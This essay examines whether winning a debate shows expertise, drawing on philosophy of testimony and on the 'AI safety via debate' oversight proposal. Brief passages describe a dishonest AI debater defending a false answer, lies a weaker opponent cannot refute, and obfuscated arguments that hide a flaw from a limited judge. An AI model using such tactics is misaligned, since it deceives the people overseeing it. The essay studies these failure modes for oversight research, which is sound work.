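# Argumentative Skill as Evidence of Expertise and the Obfuscated Arguments Problem in AI Debate

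## Judging experts one cannot check, and the AI debate proposal

Someone who lacks the knowledge to check an expert's claims can still watch two experts argue and side with the winner. Philosophers study how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert, which they call the novice/two-experts problem. Since 2018, artificial intelligence researchers have studied a closely related problem in AI debate, a method for training or checking AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Both groups need to know what the listener has learned when the better arguer wins.

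A person can win an argument against someone who knows the subject better, as a dispute on German television shows. On 27 January 2019, two professors, the chest specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, met on the talk show *Anne Will* to argue about nitrogen oxides, the exhaust gases that had German cities considering bans on diesel cars. European law set the limit at 40 micrograms per cubic metre. The German Society for Pneumology had concluded from some 400 papers that even lower concentrations harm elderly and ill people. Köhler had answered with a statement that 113 others co-signed. He argued that smokers breathe in concentrations a million times higher and do not die within months, so the studies must have mistaken a correlation for a cause. In *Experts*, a survey of how laypeople can identify experts, Grundmann describes Köhler as quick-witted and Wichmann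 as awkward, constantly citing numbers and studies. The audience came away baffled, with Köhler slightly ahead. But it was Wichmann who did research on nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of scientific experts shared his view. This is a single case, and Grundmann chose it to warn against trusting good arguers.

### The novice/two-experts problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person without medical knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. He argues that a proper test would examine whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatment is right, and that nobody can judge either without knowing medicine. He concludes that only a doctor can unmask a false doctor, and that craftsmen in general can judge only others in their own craft. The argument depends on the assumption that the only way to test experts is to check their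 work using knowledge of their subject, and much of the later discussion is about whether that assumption holds.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a layperson who believes something only because she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. She has not done the research, may lack the talent to do it, and may be unable to assess or even understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig still counts her belief as rational, since otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational. But she remains dependent on experts. She may catch a few obvious quacks by asking the right questions, but beyond that she has to ask other experts, which only extends her reliance on them. When the experts themselves disagree, Hardwig grants that she has no method for deciding, and must either suspend belief or settle the matter on some admittedly nonrational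 basis.

Alvin Goldman gave the problem its current form in *Experts* (2001), where he sums up Hardwig's position as the claim that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. (Hardwig's own phrase, in a 1991 paper, was "at least partially blind", though he soon dropped the qualifier.) Goldman objects that "blind" seems to rule out any rational justification for trusting an expert, which would be scepticism of a sort. According to Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, the usual reply to Hardwig is that laypeople normally have indirect evidence, such as several sources confirming the same report, or an informant's history of honesty or correct predictions.

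That reply is harder to defend when two experts contradict each other. Goldman points out that a novice cannot be entitled to believe both, so she gets no help from the view, held by some philosophers, that hearers may accept what they are told unless they have reason not to. She also cannot judge the experts by her own opinions in the field, as one scientist might judge another, because she has none or does not trust them enough to use them. Lack of time, money or ability will keep her from becoming an expert before she has to decide. Goldman compares her to a juror listening to two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether similar outside checks exist for intellectual experts.

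He defines such an expert by what the person gets right, not by reputation. Experts in a field hold more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. They must also know a substantial body of truths, so that someone who slightly outdoes a badly misinformed public does not qualify, and have the skill to reach true answers to new questions. Grundmann thinks that measuring expertise by true beliefs counts the wrong people as experts. He imagines Max, who can't do mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who immediately answers any question he asks. Max ends up with true beliefs on any mathematical question, but he is not a mathematician. Grundmann would therefore define expertise by the evidence a person holds and the ability to reason from it. Max would be as useful as his friend to a novice who only wants the right answer, but he would do much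 worse in a live argument, so even a perfectly reliable source can lose a debate.

Expert argument is hard for novices to follow because they cannot check some of its claims. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot assess whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. A novice may not understand the words of an esoteric statement, or may understand them and still be unable to tell whether it is true. Köhler's case mixed the two kinds. The claim that smokers do not die within months of starting is exoteric, since anyone can confirm it. Whether that fact has any bearing on an ill person who breathes city air for years is esoteric. So is the charge that the studies confused correlation with cause, even though it sounds familiar. Goldman adds that novices are also badly placed to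 judge how strongly evidence supports a conclusion.

Whether a statement is esoteric depends on what the listener is in a position to check. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but people outdoors in Santa Fe that day will be able to check by looking up. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right has good evidence of that person's expertise without having acquired any herself.

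Track records of this kind are one of five sources of evidence Goldman lists, and he thinks they may be the novice's best. The others are the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's, the agreement of further experts, appraisals by people qualified to rate the experts (including formal credentials), and signs of interest or bias. The German viewers could have used several of these after a few minutes on Wikipedia. But only the arguments bear on how much winning a debate should count as evidence. Goldman believes that arguments can count even when most of their content is esoteric, because one expert may show "dialectical superiority" by rebutting the other's evidence while her own goes unrebutted.

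### The 2018 debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, faced a similar problem while looking for ways to train AI systems to do what people want at the AI company OpenAI. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the system to copy. For others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise a good attempt. For still others, the person cannot even judge the result, because the answer is too hard to understand or has a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might itself be flawed, and someone would have to point that out in turn. Debate lets this exchange continue. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving describes debate as a variant of Christiano's earlier work on splitting complex questions into easier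 ones.

In the debate game, two copies of a system receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them told the most true and useful things. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses, and the system learns by playing against itself, as the best Go programs did. Once training has worked, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate. Most later discussion considers debates in which the answers differ, where the debater defending the correct answer is called honest and the one defending the incorrect answer is called dishonest.

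Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can't think of anything else to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither debater has to list every consideration, but one who switches to Hawaii partway through loses. The full argument for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one branch. Irving and colleagues hope that strong opponents will pick the branch that matters.

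A debate can settle a very large question by following one branch of the argument, as in counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^100, which has 31 digits. The judge could never count them, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob again picks a part, and after about a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Researchers call splitting a claim into sub-claims meant to establish it a decomposition. This one works because an error in the total must come from an error in one of the parts, and Bob can tell which part. Researchers later identified obfuscated arguments, which are known to be wrong although neither debater can locate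 the flawed step with reasonable effort.

The proposal depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In their own small test, two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time, or about 74% if the dishonest debater did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. The debaters could not lie about a pixel or use words to persuade, so the experiment tested the selective use of evidence and hardly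 tested rhetoric.

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, and theorists treat such procedures as practical. The judge is modeled as a polynomial-time procedure H that reads a question q and the statements in the debate, and outputs 1 to accept. With a single adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x) = 1, meaning that there is some statement x that makes the judge accept. This covers problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as sudoku. Adding an opponent changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, so there must be a statement x that makes the judge accept whatever the opponent's reply y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every".

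If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting primes and playing perfect Go with a turn limit. The proof is short because theorists already knew how to write any PSPACE problem as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every", and two debaters can play out that chain as a game. So a judge with very limited computing power could in principle supervise debaters exponentially more capable than itself.

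Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. It rests on the strong assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judging procedure to suit each problem, whereas a human judge already has habits and weaknesses. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the assumption about computing power, describing protocols that favour the debater with the correct answer even when that debater's computing time is limited.

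### How the roles correspond

The judge in AI debate is in the position of Goldman's novice, and the debaters are in the position of the experts. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser, right or wrong, argues to the judge without an opponent. The judge in consultancy is in roughly the same position as Hardwig's layperson, who faces only one expert. If judges do no better with two debaters than with one consultant, adding an opponent has not helped them.

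In Goldman's terms, narrowing a debate is a way to turn an esoteric dispute into an exoteric one. Anyone can check the eclipse prediction when the day arrives, and the judge can check the count of primes once the debaters have reduced it to one number. Irving and colleagues extend the idea to a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater has to name the first mistake, the other defends that step, and they continue until a single inference remains. The judge might then see that a conclusion about "functors" follows from three statements both sides accept, without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement with a hidden flaw that the opponent fails to point out.

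Goldman's problem differs from AI debate in the relative ability of the two sides. Goldman's novice supposes that one expert may know more than the other, and uses their arguments to find out which. Irving and colleagues describe a similar inference, in which an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game can guess which is stronger, even though the moves are beyond her. But the debaters they propose to train are copies of one system, matched in strength by design because a much stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker one could not refute. Neither copy is the greater expert. Both have the same credentials, past record and desire to win, and a third copy's agreement would add little evidence, much as Goldman gives no extra weight to a guru's followers when they repeat the guru's opinion. Leaving aside luck and the advantage of speaking first or last, the judge can infer from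 a win only that one answer was easier to defend. A win is therefore evidence of truth only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones.

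## The case that winning an argument is evidence of expertise

A listener can gain a reason to believe an argument's conclusion in two ways. If she can see that the premises are true and that they strongly support the conclusion, she has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification. A novice listening to two experts debate rarely gets this, because she cannot check their esoteric premises and each expert usually disputes how much the other's premises prove. But if one expert argues in a way that suggests greater knowledge, she can infer that this expert's conclusion is probably right, which Goldman calls indirect argumentative justification.

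In Goldman's example, two experts, here called Ada and Ben, debate an unspecified question in front of a novice. Whenever Ben offers evidence for his conclusion, Ada answers with an apparent rebuttal. When Ada offers evidence for hers, Ben never manages to answer. The novice cannot tell whether Ada's rebuttals are correct or how well her evidence supports her conclusion, so she has no direct justification for believing Ada. Goldman still thinks Ada's dialectical superiority is a reasonable sign that she has greater expertise on the question, meaning more information, a better method for using it, or both.

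### Goldman's two inferences

The novice can infer which expert is probably right without having a view of her own about the subject. She first asks what would best explain the way the debate went. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, and a mechanic uses it when he hears a noise and concludes that a bearing has worn out. The best explanation of the debate may be that Ada knows more than Ben. The novice then reasons that whoever knows more is more likely to have the right answer, so Ada's conclusion is probably true.

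Goldman uses this to answer Hardwig. He agrees that a layperson usually lacks the expert's reasons, but argues that she can have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's are better than the other's. He claims only that this is possible, and does not think it is easy or happens in every dispute. She also has to hear the arguments, and novices often get only the experts' conclusions or a short account in the press. A reader of such an account can't tell whether Ben had no reply or the reporter left his reply out.

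Either inference can go wrong. Ben may know more than Ada but be too nervous to show it, and even if Ada is the greater expert, she may be mistaken about this question. So Goldman calls dialectical superiority a non-conclusive indicator. He says he does not mean "merely greater debating skill", and he puts much less weight on manner than on the pattern of answered and unanswered points. He calls quick, smooth replies problematic signs. They might show that Ada had already thought through Ben's evidence, but polish and coaching can produce them too. He concludes that using this kind of justification properly is "a very delicate matter".

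Grundmann, who gives such evidence little weight, distinguishes two possible claims: that a person who argues well about a subject is likely to be an expert in it, and that when two experts disagree, the better arguer is likely to be the better expert, other things being equal. Goldman's example needs only the second claim, which is easier to defend if the novice has other grounds, such as credentials, for thinking that both people are qualified. Goldman does not assume that she has such grounds. By "experts" he means people who present themselves as experts, and either might not be one.

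### Why it matters whether experts answer each other

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives a different reason to notice who answers criticism. She asks how citizens with a high school education and web access can decide which scientists to trust. They need to judge whether a scientist has the relevant expertise, is honest, and responds to the evidence and arguments that other inquirers raise. She calls this last quality epistemic responsibility. Someone who keeps making a claim while ignoring qualified critics is dogmatic, and in her view listeners then have no reason to think the claim rests on a rational assessment of the evidence.

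Anyone can notice some failures of this kind without judging the science. In Anderson's example, a person who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils running from a four-legged hoofed animal to modern toothed whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move from the front of the head to the top. The denier simply repeats the original claim, which Anderson calls dialogic irrationality. She then imagines the denier replying that two of the animals in the series were reptiles and so could not be ancestors of whales. This reply is wrong, but it has the form of a rational response, so a layperson could not fault it as dialogically irrational.

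Ben fails Anderson's test if he keeps repeating his claims after Ada has answered them. He could pass it with bad answers, though, so the test gives the novice a reason to distrust people who ignore criticism but little help in choosing between people who reply. Anderson applies it only where a layperson can verify that a dialogue has taken place, because scientists who haven't answered a rival theory may never have noticed it. She thinks laypeople should suspend judgement until trustworthy experts reach a consensus, rather than pick the winner of a live dispute.

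According to the argumentative theory of reasoning, a psychological theory that *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning* (2014) applies to science, people evolved the ability to reason in order to argue with one another. They look for reasons that support what they already believe and check those reasons only superficially, but they are good at telling strong arguments from weak ones when someone else makes them. If this is right, Ada will probably overlook flaws in her own case, and Ben is better placed to notice them.

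In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave people arguments against the answers they had chosen on reasoning problems, and many switched to the correct answer. This is evidence that good arguments can move people towards the truth, but the participants judged the arguments for themselves, so the result supports direct justification. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to improve a group's performance when its members have common incentives but disagree about something. Two experts in a public debate disagree, but each may care more about winning than about the audience getting the right answer.

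Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, tested listeners who faced opponents of this sort. Participants chose between two answers to problems from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They gained 50 cents for a correct answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they left a problem blank. Before each problem, the experimenters showed the correct answer to two other participants, who acted as experts. One expert gained money for every listener who answered correctly, and the other for every listener who answered wrongly. The listeners knew this, but not which expert was which. In one version, the experts only named an answer. In another, they could exchange reasons and replies, with three turns each, and the listeners read a transcript.

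Reasons helped a great deal on easy problems. Listeners earned an estimated 25 cents per problem when the experts only named answers and 45 cents when the experts could exchange reasons at no cost. (Someone who left nothing blank would average 45 cents by getting 95% right.) Even listeners with below-median SAT scores improved, from 7 to 27 cents across all problems. But on hard problems, which fewer than half of participants could solve alone, the estimates were 13 cents without reasons and 12 cents with them. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that those exchanges were too hard to follow or turned into accusations of lying.

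This is good evidence that debate can help listeners, but weak evidence for Goldman's indirect route. Both experts had seen the correct answer, so a listener could not find it by working out which one knew it. More likely, listeners recognised bad reasons on the easy problems. Goldman's inference is supposed to help when the novice cannot do that. The hard problems come closest to that situation, and the exchange of reasons added nothing on them.

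### How much an unanswered argument proves

Goldman does not quantify his argument, but he uses a method that would work for this later in the same paper, where he asks how much a second expert's agreement adds to the first expert's opinion. He compares how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the initial odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

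The same method applies to an argument that nobody has rebutted. Suppose Ada's argument is either sound, meaning that its premises are true and support its conclusion, or flawed. Ben tries to rebut it in front of a judge. Let r be the chance that the judge accepts a rebuttal if the argument is flawed, and s the chance that the judge accepts one if it is sound. A sound argument then survives with probability 1 − s and a flawed one with probability 1 − r. Learning that the argument survived therefore multiplies the odds that it is sound by

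(1 − s) / (1 − r)

As an illustration with invented numbers, let r be 0.8 and s be 0.1. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. A judge who began with even odds should now think the odds are 4.5 to 1 that the argument is sound, which is a probability of about 82%. The same result appears if one imagines 100 arguments, half of them sound. Of the 50 sound ones, 45 survive, and of the 50 flawed ones, 10 survive, so 45 of the 55 survivors are sound. Other invented values give very different results:

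| r (flawed argument) | s (sound argument) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of soundness, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 40% |

When r and s are equal, survival is no evidence that the argument is sound, and when s is higher than r, survival is evidence that it is flawed. A low r also limits how much the judge can learn. If r were 0.3, survival would raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only about 59%, even if she never accepted a rebuttal of a sound argument (s = 0). The calculation covers only whether the argument is sound, and a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

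An opponent's silence therefore counts as evidence only if he would probably have found any flaw and shown it to the judge. If Ben finds a flaw 90% of the time and, when he does, convinces the judge of it 90% of the time, r is about 0.8. If he finds it only 30% of the time, r can't exceed 0.3, however persuasive he is. These figures leave out cases in which the judge accepts a mistaken objection to an argument that is flawed for some other reason.

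*Knowing from not knowing* accepts a lack of evidence against a claim as a reason to believe it if we would have known the claim was false had it been false. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, explain the same condition with likelihood ratios, using Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun. The teapot would be too small to detect, so nobody would have evidence against it whether or not it existed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the lack of evidence is no reason to believe in the teapot.

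People who stay silent when questioned, by contrast, usually have a reason to speak. Young and colleagues propose that silence often comes from a conflict between wanting others to believe something and needing to be accurate. On this account, Ben would like to say that Ada is wrong, and his silence suggests that he knows of no honest way to say so. The inference is weaker if he knows little about the subject, because ignorance would also explain his silence. It is also weaker if he is free to make things up, because he could then have invented an objection.

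Ordinary listeners seem to make these adjustments. Young and colleagues asked 325 British participants what to conclude when a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. Participants took the silence as evidence against whatever the politician would have wanted to say. They drew a stronger conclusion about the finance minister than about a junior member of parliament with no role in the government's finances. They also drew a stronger conclusion when the question came in parliament, where they had read that lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked it in the street.

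Silence is weaker evidence of agreement when people have other reasons not to speak. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg holds that people in a conversation may assume by default that silence indicates acceptance, but *Silence and Objecting* (2018) criticises this view as disconnected from the actual world. A formal debate suits this assumption better, because Ben has both a turn to speak and a motive to object. If he attacks some of Ada's premises but not others, the ones he leaves unchallenged gain some support. Dellsén (2017), in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, similarly argues that, in science, open disagreement among experts gives laypeople a positive reason to trust them where they agree.

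In Goldman's example, the novice infers that Ben knows less than Ada because he never answers her arguments. But the formula also implies that the less Ben knows, the less his silence shows that her arguments are sound, because he was less likely to find a flaw in them. The novice also can't treat each unanswered argument as separate evidence. Two of them would multiply the odds by about 20 if Ben's chances of catching the two flaws were independent, but someone who misses one flaw because he doesn't know the subject will probably miss the next. A one-sided debate may therefore be good evidence that Ada knows more than Ben but poor evidence that she is right. Ben's silence about an argument is the strongest evidence that it is sound when he has already shown that he can find flaws in other arguments.

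## The case that winning an argument mainly shows rhetorical skill

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the rhetoric teacher Gorgias tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery. The doctor could not persuade them, but Gorgias could, using only rhetoric. He adds that if a doctor and an orator competed before a city's assembly for the post of public doctor, the citizens would choose the orator.

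When Socrates asks about the audience, Gorgias agrees that the orator is more persuasive than a doctor about health only before a crowd. Socrates takes this to mean people who know nothing about health, since an orator would hardly persuade doctors better than another doctor would. The orator knows nothing about health either, so Socrates concludes that an ignorant speaker persuades an ignorant audience better than an expert does. An orator therefore need not learn any subject if he has a technique for seeming to know more than the experts. Later, Socrates imagines a doctor and a pastry cook competing before children over which of them understands good food, and says that the doctor would starve.

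In one of Gorgias's stories, rhetoric worked in favour of medical knowledge, because patients accepted the treatment their doctor recommended. In the other, set in the assembly, it worked against medical knowledge. A listener who knows only that Gorgias won has learned that he speaks well, but nothing about medicine. Grundmann distinguishes cognitive experts, who are good at producing judgements, from performative experts, who are good at doing things such as building tables, playing chess or, in Gorgias's case, persuading people. A novice who wants to know who understands health may instead learn from a debate who is best at persuading.

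Plato's examples show that a skilled speaker can win an argument without expertise, but not that this happens often. Modern critics of Goldman give reasons to expect it wherever people profit from winning.

### Performances that money can buy

American courts have complained about hired experts since the nineteenth century. In 1858 the Supreme Court said that opposite opinions from people professing to be experts "may be obtained to any amount". By the end of the century, newspapers and legal journals were attacking expert witnesses as partisans who contradicted one another and confused juries.

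The legal scholar Scott Brewer, in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), considers how a judge or juror without scientific training might choose between two scientists. She is not equipped to second-guess the science. She could look for self-contradiction and other lapses in reasoning, but few of an expert's mistakes are obvious enough for her to notice. She could compare credentials, but these are often evenly matched. This leaves her to judge how confident and sincere each witness appears, and Brewer sees no reason to think that a persuasive demeanour has any particular connection with whether a witness's claims are well founded.

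Goldman cites Brewer's further point that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people will pay a high price for it, as they did when the sophists taught for pay in ancient Greece and still do in adversarial legal systems. A litigant with weak science has at least as much reason to hire a reassuring witness as a litigant with strong science, so a witness's ease is not a reliable sign of knowledge. Brewer concludes that a nonexpert choosing between two sincere scientists with similar credentials will do no better on average than by tossing a coin. His remedy is to have people trained in both law and science decide such cases, which replaces nonexperts rather than helping them choose.

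In a poll of about 200 audience members before a lecture by the British judge Lord Leggatt, published as *Would you believe it?* (2022), 85% said that a witness's demeanour may offer important information about honesty. Spottswood (2011), in *Live Hearings and Paper Trials*, argues that this belief is false, citing a large body of research indicating that lying or mistaken witnesses are more likely to deceive a judge who watches them than one who reads a transcript. Both works concern whether to believe a witness, not which of two scientists knows more, but they suggest that a novice who wants to discount polished delivery should read a debate instead of watching it.

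Goldman could accept all of this, because his main evidence is the pattern of answered and unanswered points, which a transcript preserves. Guerrero (2017), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, argues that coaching can produce this pattern too. He focuses on experts who know far more than their novice listeners and have different interests, such as manufacturers addressing consumers. Because the novice isn't following the technical detail, Guerrero sees almost no limit to what coaching can achieve. A good coach would train a witness to respond confidently to every objection, even those the witness can't really answer.

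Goldman's description of dialectical superiority leaves room for a debater to win through rhetorical skill. In his example, the winning expert offers a rebuttal each time, which Goldman calls "ostensible" because the novice cannot judge whether it is real. If anything that looks like a rebuttal counts, a coached speaker can supply as many as the debate requires, but if only correct ones count, the novice cannot tell how many there have been. So even if Goldman's definition excludes mere debating skill, the novice cannot tell whether that skill explains the win.

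An opponent can point out empty replies. If Ada, the winner in Goldman's example, responds to Ben's evidence by changing the subject, Ben can say so and the novice can check. This works for crude evasions, as when Anderson's evolution denier repeats the claim that a palaeontologist has just answered. It works less well against a reply that is relevant but wrong, since the novice then has Ben's word against Ada's.

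Even a win that comes from superior knowledge can mislead. Guerrero distinguishes speakers' relative expertise from their sincerity, and notes that industries such as tobacco have used expert testimony to spread false claims. A dishonest expert may know which misleading argument her opponent will find hardest to answer. If she wins by using it, a novice can correctly infer that she knows more, but not that her conclusion is probably true.

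### Telling knowledge from debating skill

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that a debate can expose people who have hardly studied an issue or who argue badly, but denies that it can distinguish experts from non-experts among the remaining speakers. In disputes such as the one over climate change, both genuine experts and industry's paid advocates can reply smoothly, which shows only that they are familiar with the issue and speak well. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

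Preparing for a debate takes much less work than becoming an expert. A speaker can memorise the usual objections and a reply to each without being able to answer new questions, which Goldman counts as part of expertise. Answers to unexpected questions might therefore be better evidence of expertise than a rehearsed debate. But the novice would need to know which questions are unexpected, and she would still have to judge the answers.

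Levy also thinks that such tests are least useful in the disputes where people most need them. He argues that if track records were easy to read, people would already have used them to settle the dispute. The same reasoning applies to arguments. When one side plainly has no answers, audiences can notice, and the dispute is less likely to last. The disputes that persist will tend to be ones in which both sides sound competent, and Levy thinks this is part of the reason that disputes about climate change continue. Goldman's example, in which Ben never manages a reply, would then be rare among the disputes that still trouble novices.

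According to Levy, telling two competent-sounding speakers apart takes expertise in their subject. He compares a novice who tries to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges a question in someone else's field. An expert on viral evolution, for instance, typically isn't competent to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Levy argues that if trained scientists are unreliable outside their own fields, novices can't expect to do better.

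This comparison may prove less than Levy wants, because Goldman's novice is judging two people, while the trespasser is trying to answer a scientific question. Levy replies that judging the people requires the same knowledge, since without it differences in rhetorical ability will drive the judgement. But he concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, because the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about. Irving and colleagues rely on this possibility when they have AI debaters narrow a long dispute to a single step.

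Levy's claim that prepared debaters will always outshine experts is also an empirical prediction, which he does not test. In Boudreau and McCubbins's study, listeners faced one expert who profited from misleading them. An exchange of reasons still helped them on easy problems, but not on hard ones. That result fits a more limited version of the criticism, in which listeners can resist a misleading speaker only when they can follow the argument.

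### When it may be right not to change one's mind

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes the same difficulty in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory about the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals of the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. A judge who responds this way accepts nearly every rebuttal, whether the argument under attack is sound or flawed, so an argument's defeat is no evidence against it.

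Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Their books explained the story of Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven to him, but they contradicted one another, so at least three of the four that had convinced him were false. Because anyone can see that the theories conflict, he could test his ability to judge such arguments without knowing any ancient history.

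Alexander concludes that if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of whether it is true, and he should keep the opinion he started with. In ancient history, he accepts what the professors say even when he hears a clever case against them. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness" and thinks it is a sensible defence for most people, since otherwise any politician or dishonest businessman could talk them into anything.

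Alexander applies the policy to himself only for infamously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. The restriction matters because some of the cranks he read were unusually gifted writers, so his record with them is poor evidence of how he would judge an ordinary disagreement between two scientists. The policy also preserves whatever a person already believes. Someone who grew up believing in astrology could use it to ignore good arguments against astrology. Alexander is glad that some people never learn this helplessness, because they are the ones who can discover that a basic belief is wrong.

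### How much weak evidence is worth

Goldman says only that dialectical superiority is a non-conclusive indicator of expertise, so these critics do not refute him by giving examples of polished speakers who are wrong. His position suggests, though he does not put it in these words, that even weak evidence can justify leaning towards one expert.

But a sign can also be so unreliable that it provides no evidence. Goldman himself shows this in discussing agreement between experts. Suppose that whenever one expert holds an opinion, a second has an 80% chance of sharing it, whether or not it is true. The second expert's agreement then adds nothing to the novice's evidence. It adds something only if the second expert is more likely to share the first's true opinions than the false ones. By the same standard, winning a debate is evidence only if true conclusions win more often than false ones.

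Rhetorical skill affects both rebuttal rates introduced earlier: r, the chance that the judge accepts a rebuttal of a flawed argument, and s, the chance that she accepts a rebuttal of a sound one. Suppose Ben is the greater expert but speaks badly. He finds 90% of the flaws in Ada's arguments but gets the judge to see only a third of those, so r is 0.3 when he rebuts. Ada can make sound arguments look refuted, which raises s when she rebuts. If r and s are both 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.7, or 1, and the novice can't learn anything about whether an argument is sound from the fact that it survived.

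Goldman's novice sees more than one argument survive, however. She sees one expert's case stand while the other's falls. Suppose that exactly one of the two cases is sound, that the same rates apply to both speakers, and that the success of one rebuttal does not affect the other. The sound case then wins with probability r(1 − s), and the flawed case wins with probability s(1 − r). In the remaining debates, both cases stand or both fall. If the novice began with even odds, the odds that a clear winner is right are

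r(1 − s) / s(1 − r)

With r at 0.8 and s at 0.1, the odds are 36 to 1. When r and s are equal, they are 1 to 1, so a clear win is worthless as evidence. A novice will rarely know which sort of debate she is watching, but she can average over the possibilities. These examples again use invented numbers:

| What the novice expects of such debates | Odds that a clear winner is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
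| All have r = 0.8 and s = 0.1 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Half are like that, and half have r = s = 0.3 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One in ten is like that, and the rest have r = s = 0.3 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| One in ten is like that, and the rest have r = 0.3 and s = 0.4 | 0.9 to 1 | 48% |

The reply that weak evidence is still evidence is strong if the objection is only that rhetoric might have decided the debate. A novice who thinks half of such debates are useless as evidence can still be 80% confident in a clear winner. The reply is weak if she thinks almost all of them are useless, and it fails if rhetorical polish usually helps the wrong side.

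Levy's argument implies that the novice cannot find out which of these situations she is in. He grants that people's ordinary sensitivity to signs of unreliability filters out some bad testimony, so trust in experts is not groundless. But he says people on both sides of a lasting dispute use the same signs. Climate sceptics also look at credentials and listen to speakers who seem to have good answers. In his view, people use such signs only to extend the trust they already have in certain institutions and sources to new speakers and claims, so the signs help only people who already trust good sources.

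A novice may be able to get around this problem. Some disputes end in a result that anyone can check, such as whether an eclipse came when predicted. The novice could look back at those disputes and count how often the better arguer was right. Researchers on AI debate do something similar when they test judges on questions whose answers the researchers already know. But the settled disputes may differ from the unsettled ones, which is Levy's point about why some disputes persist.

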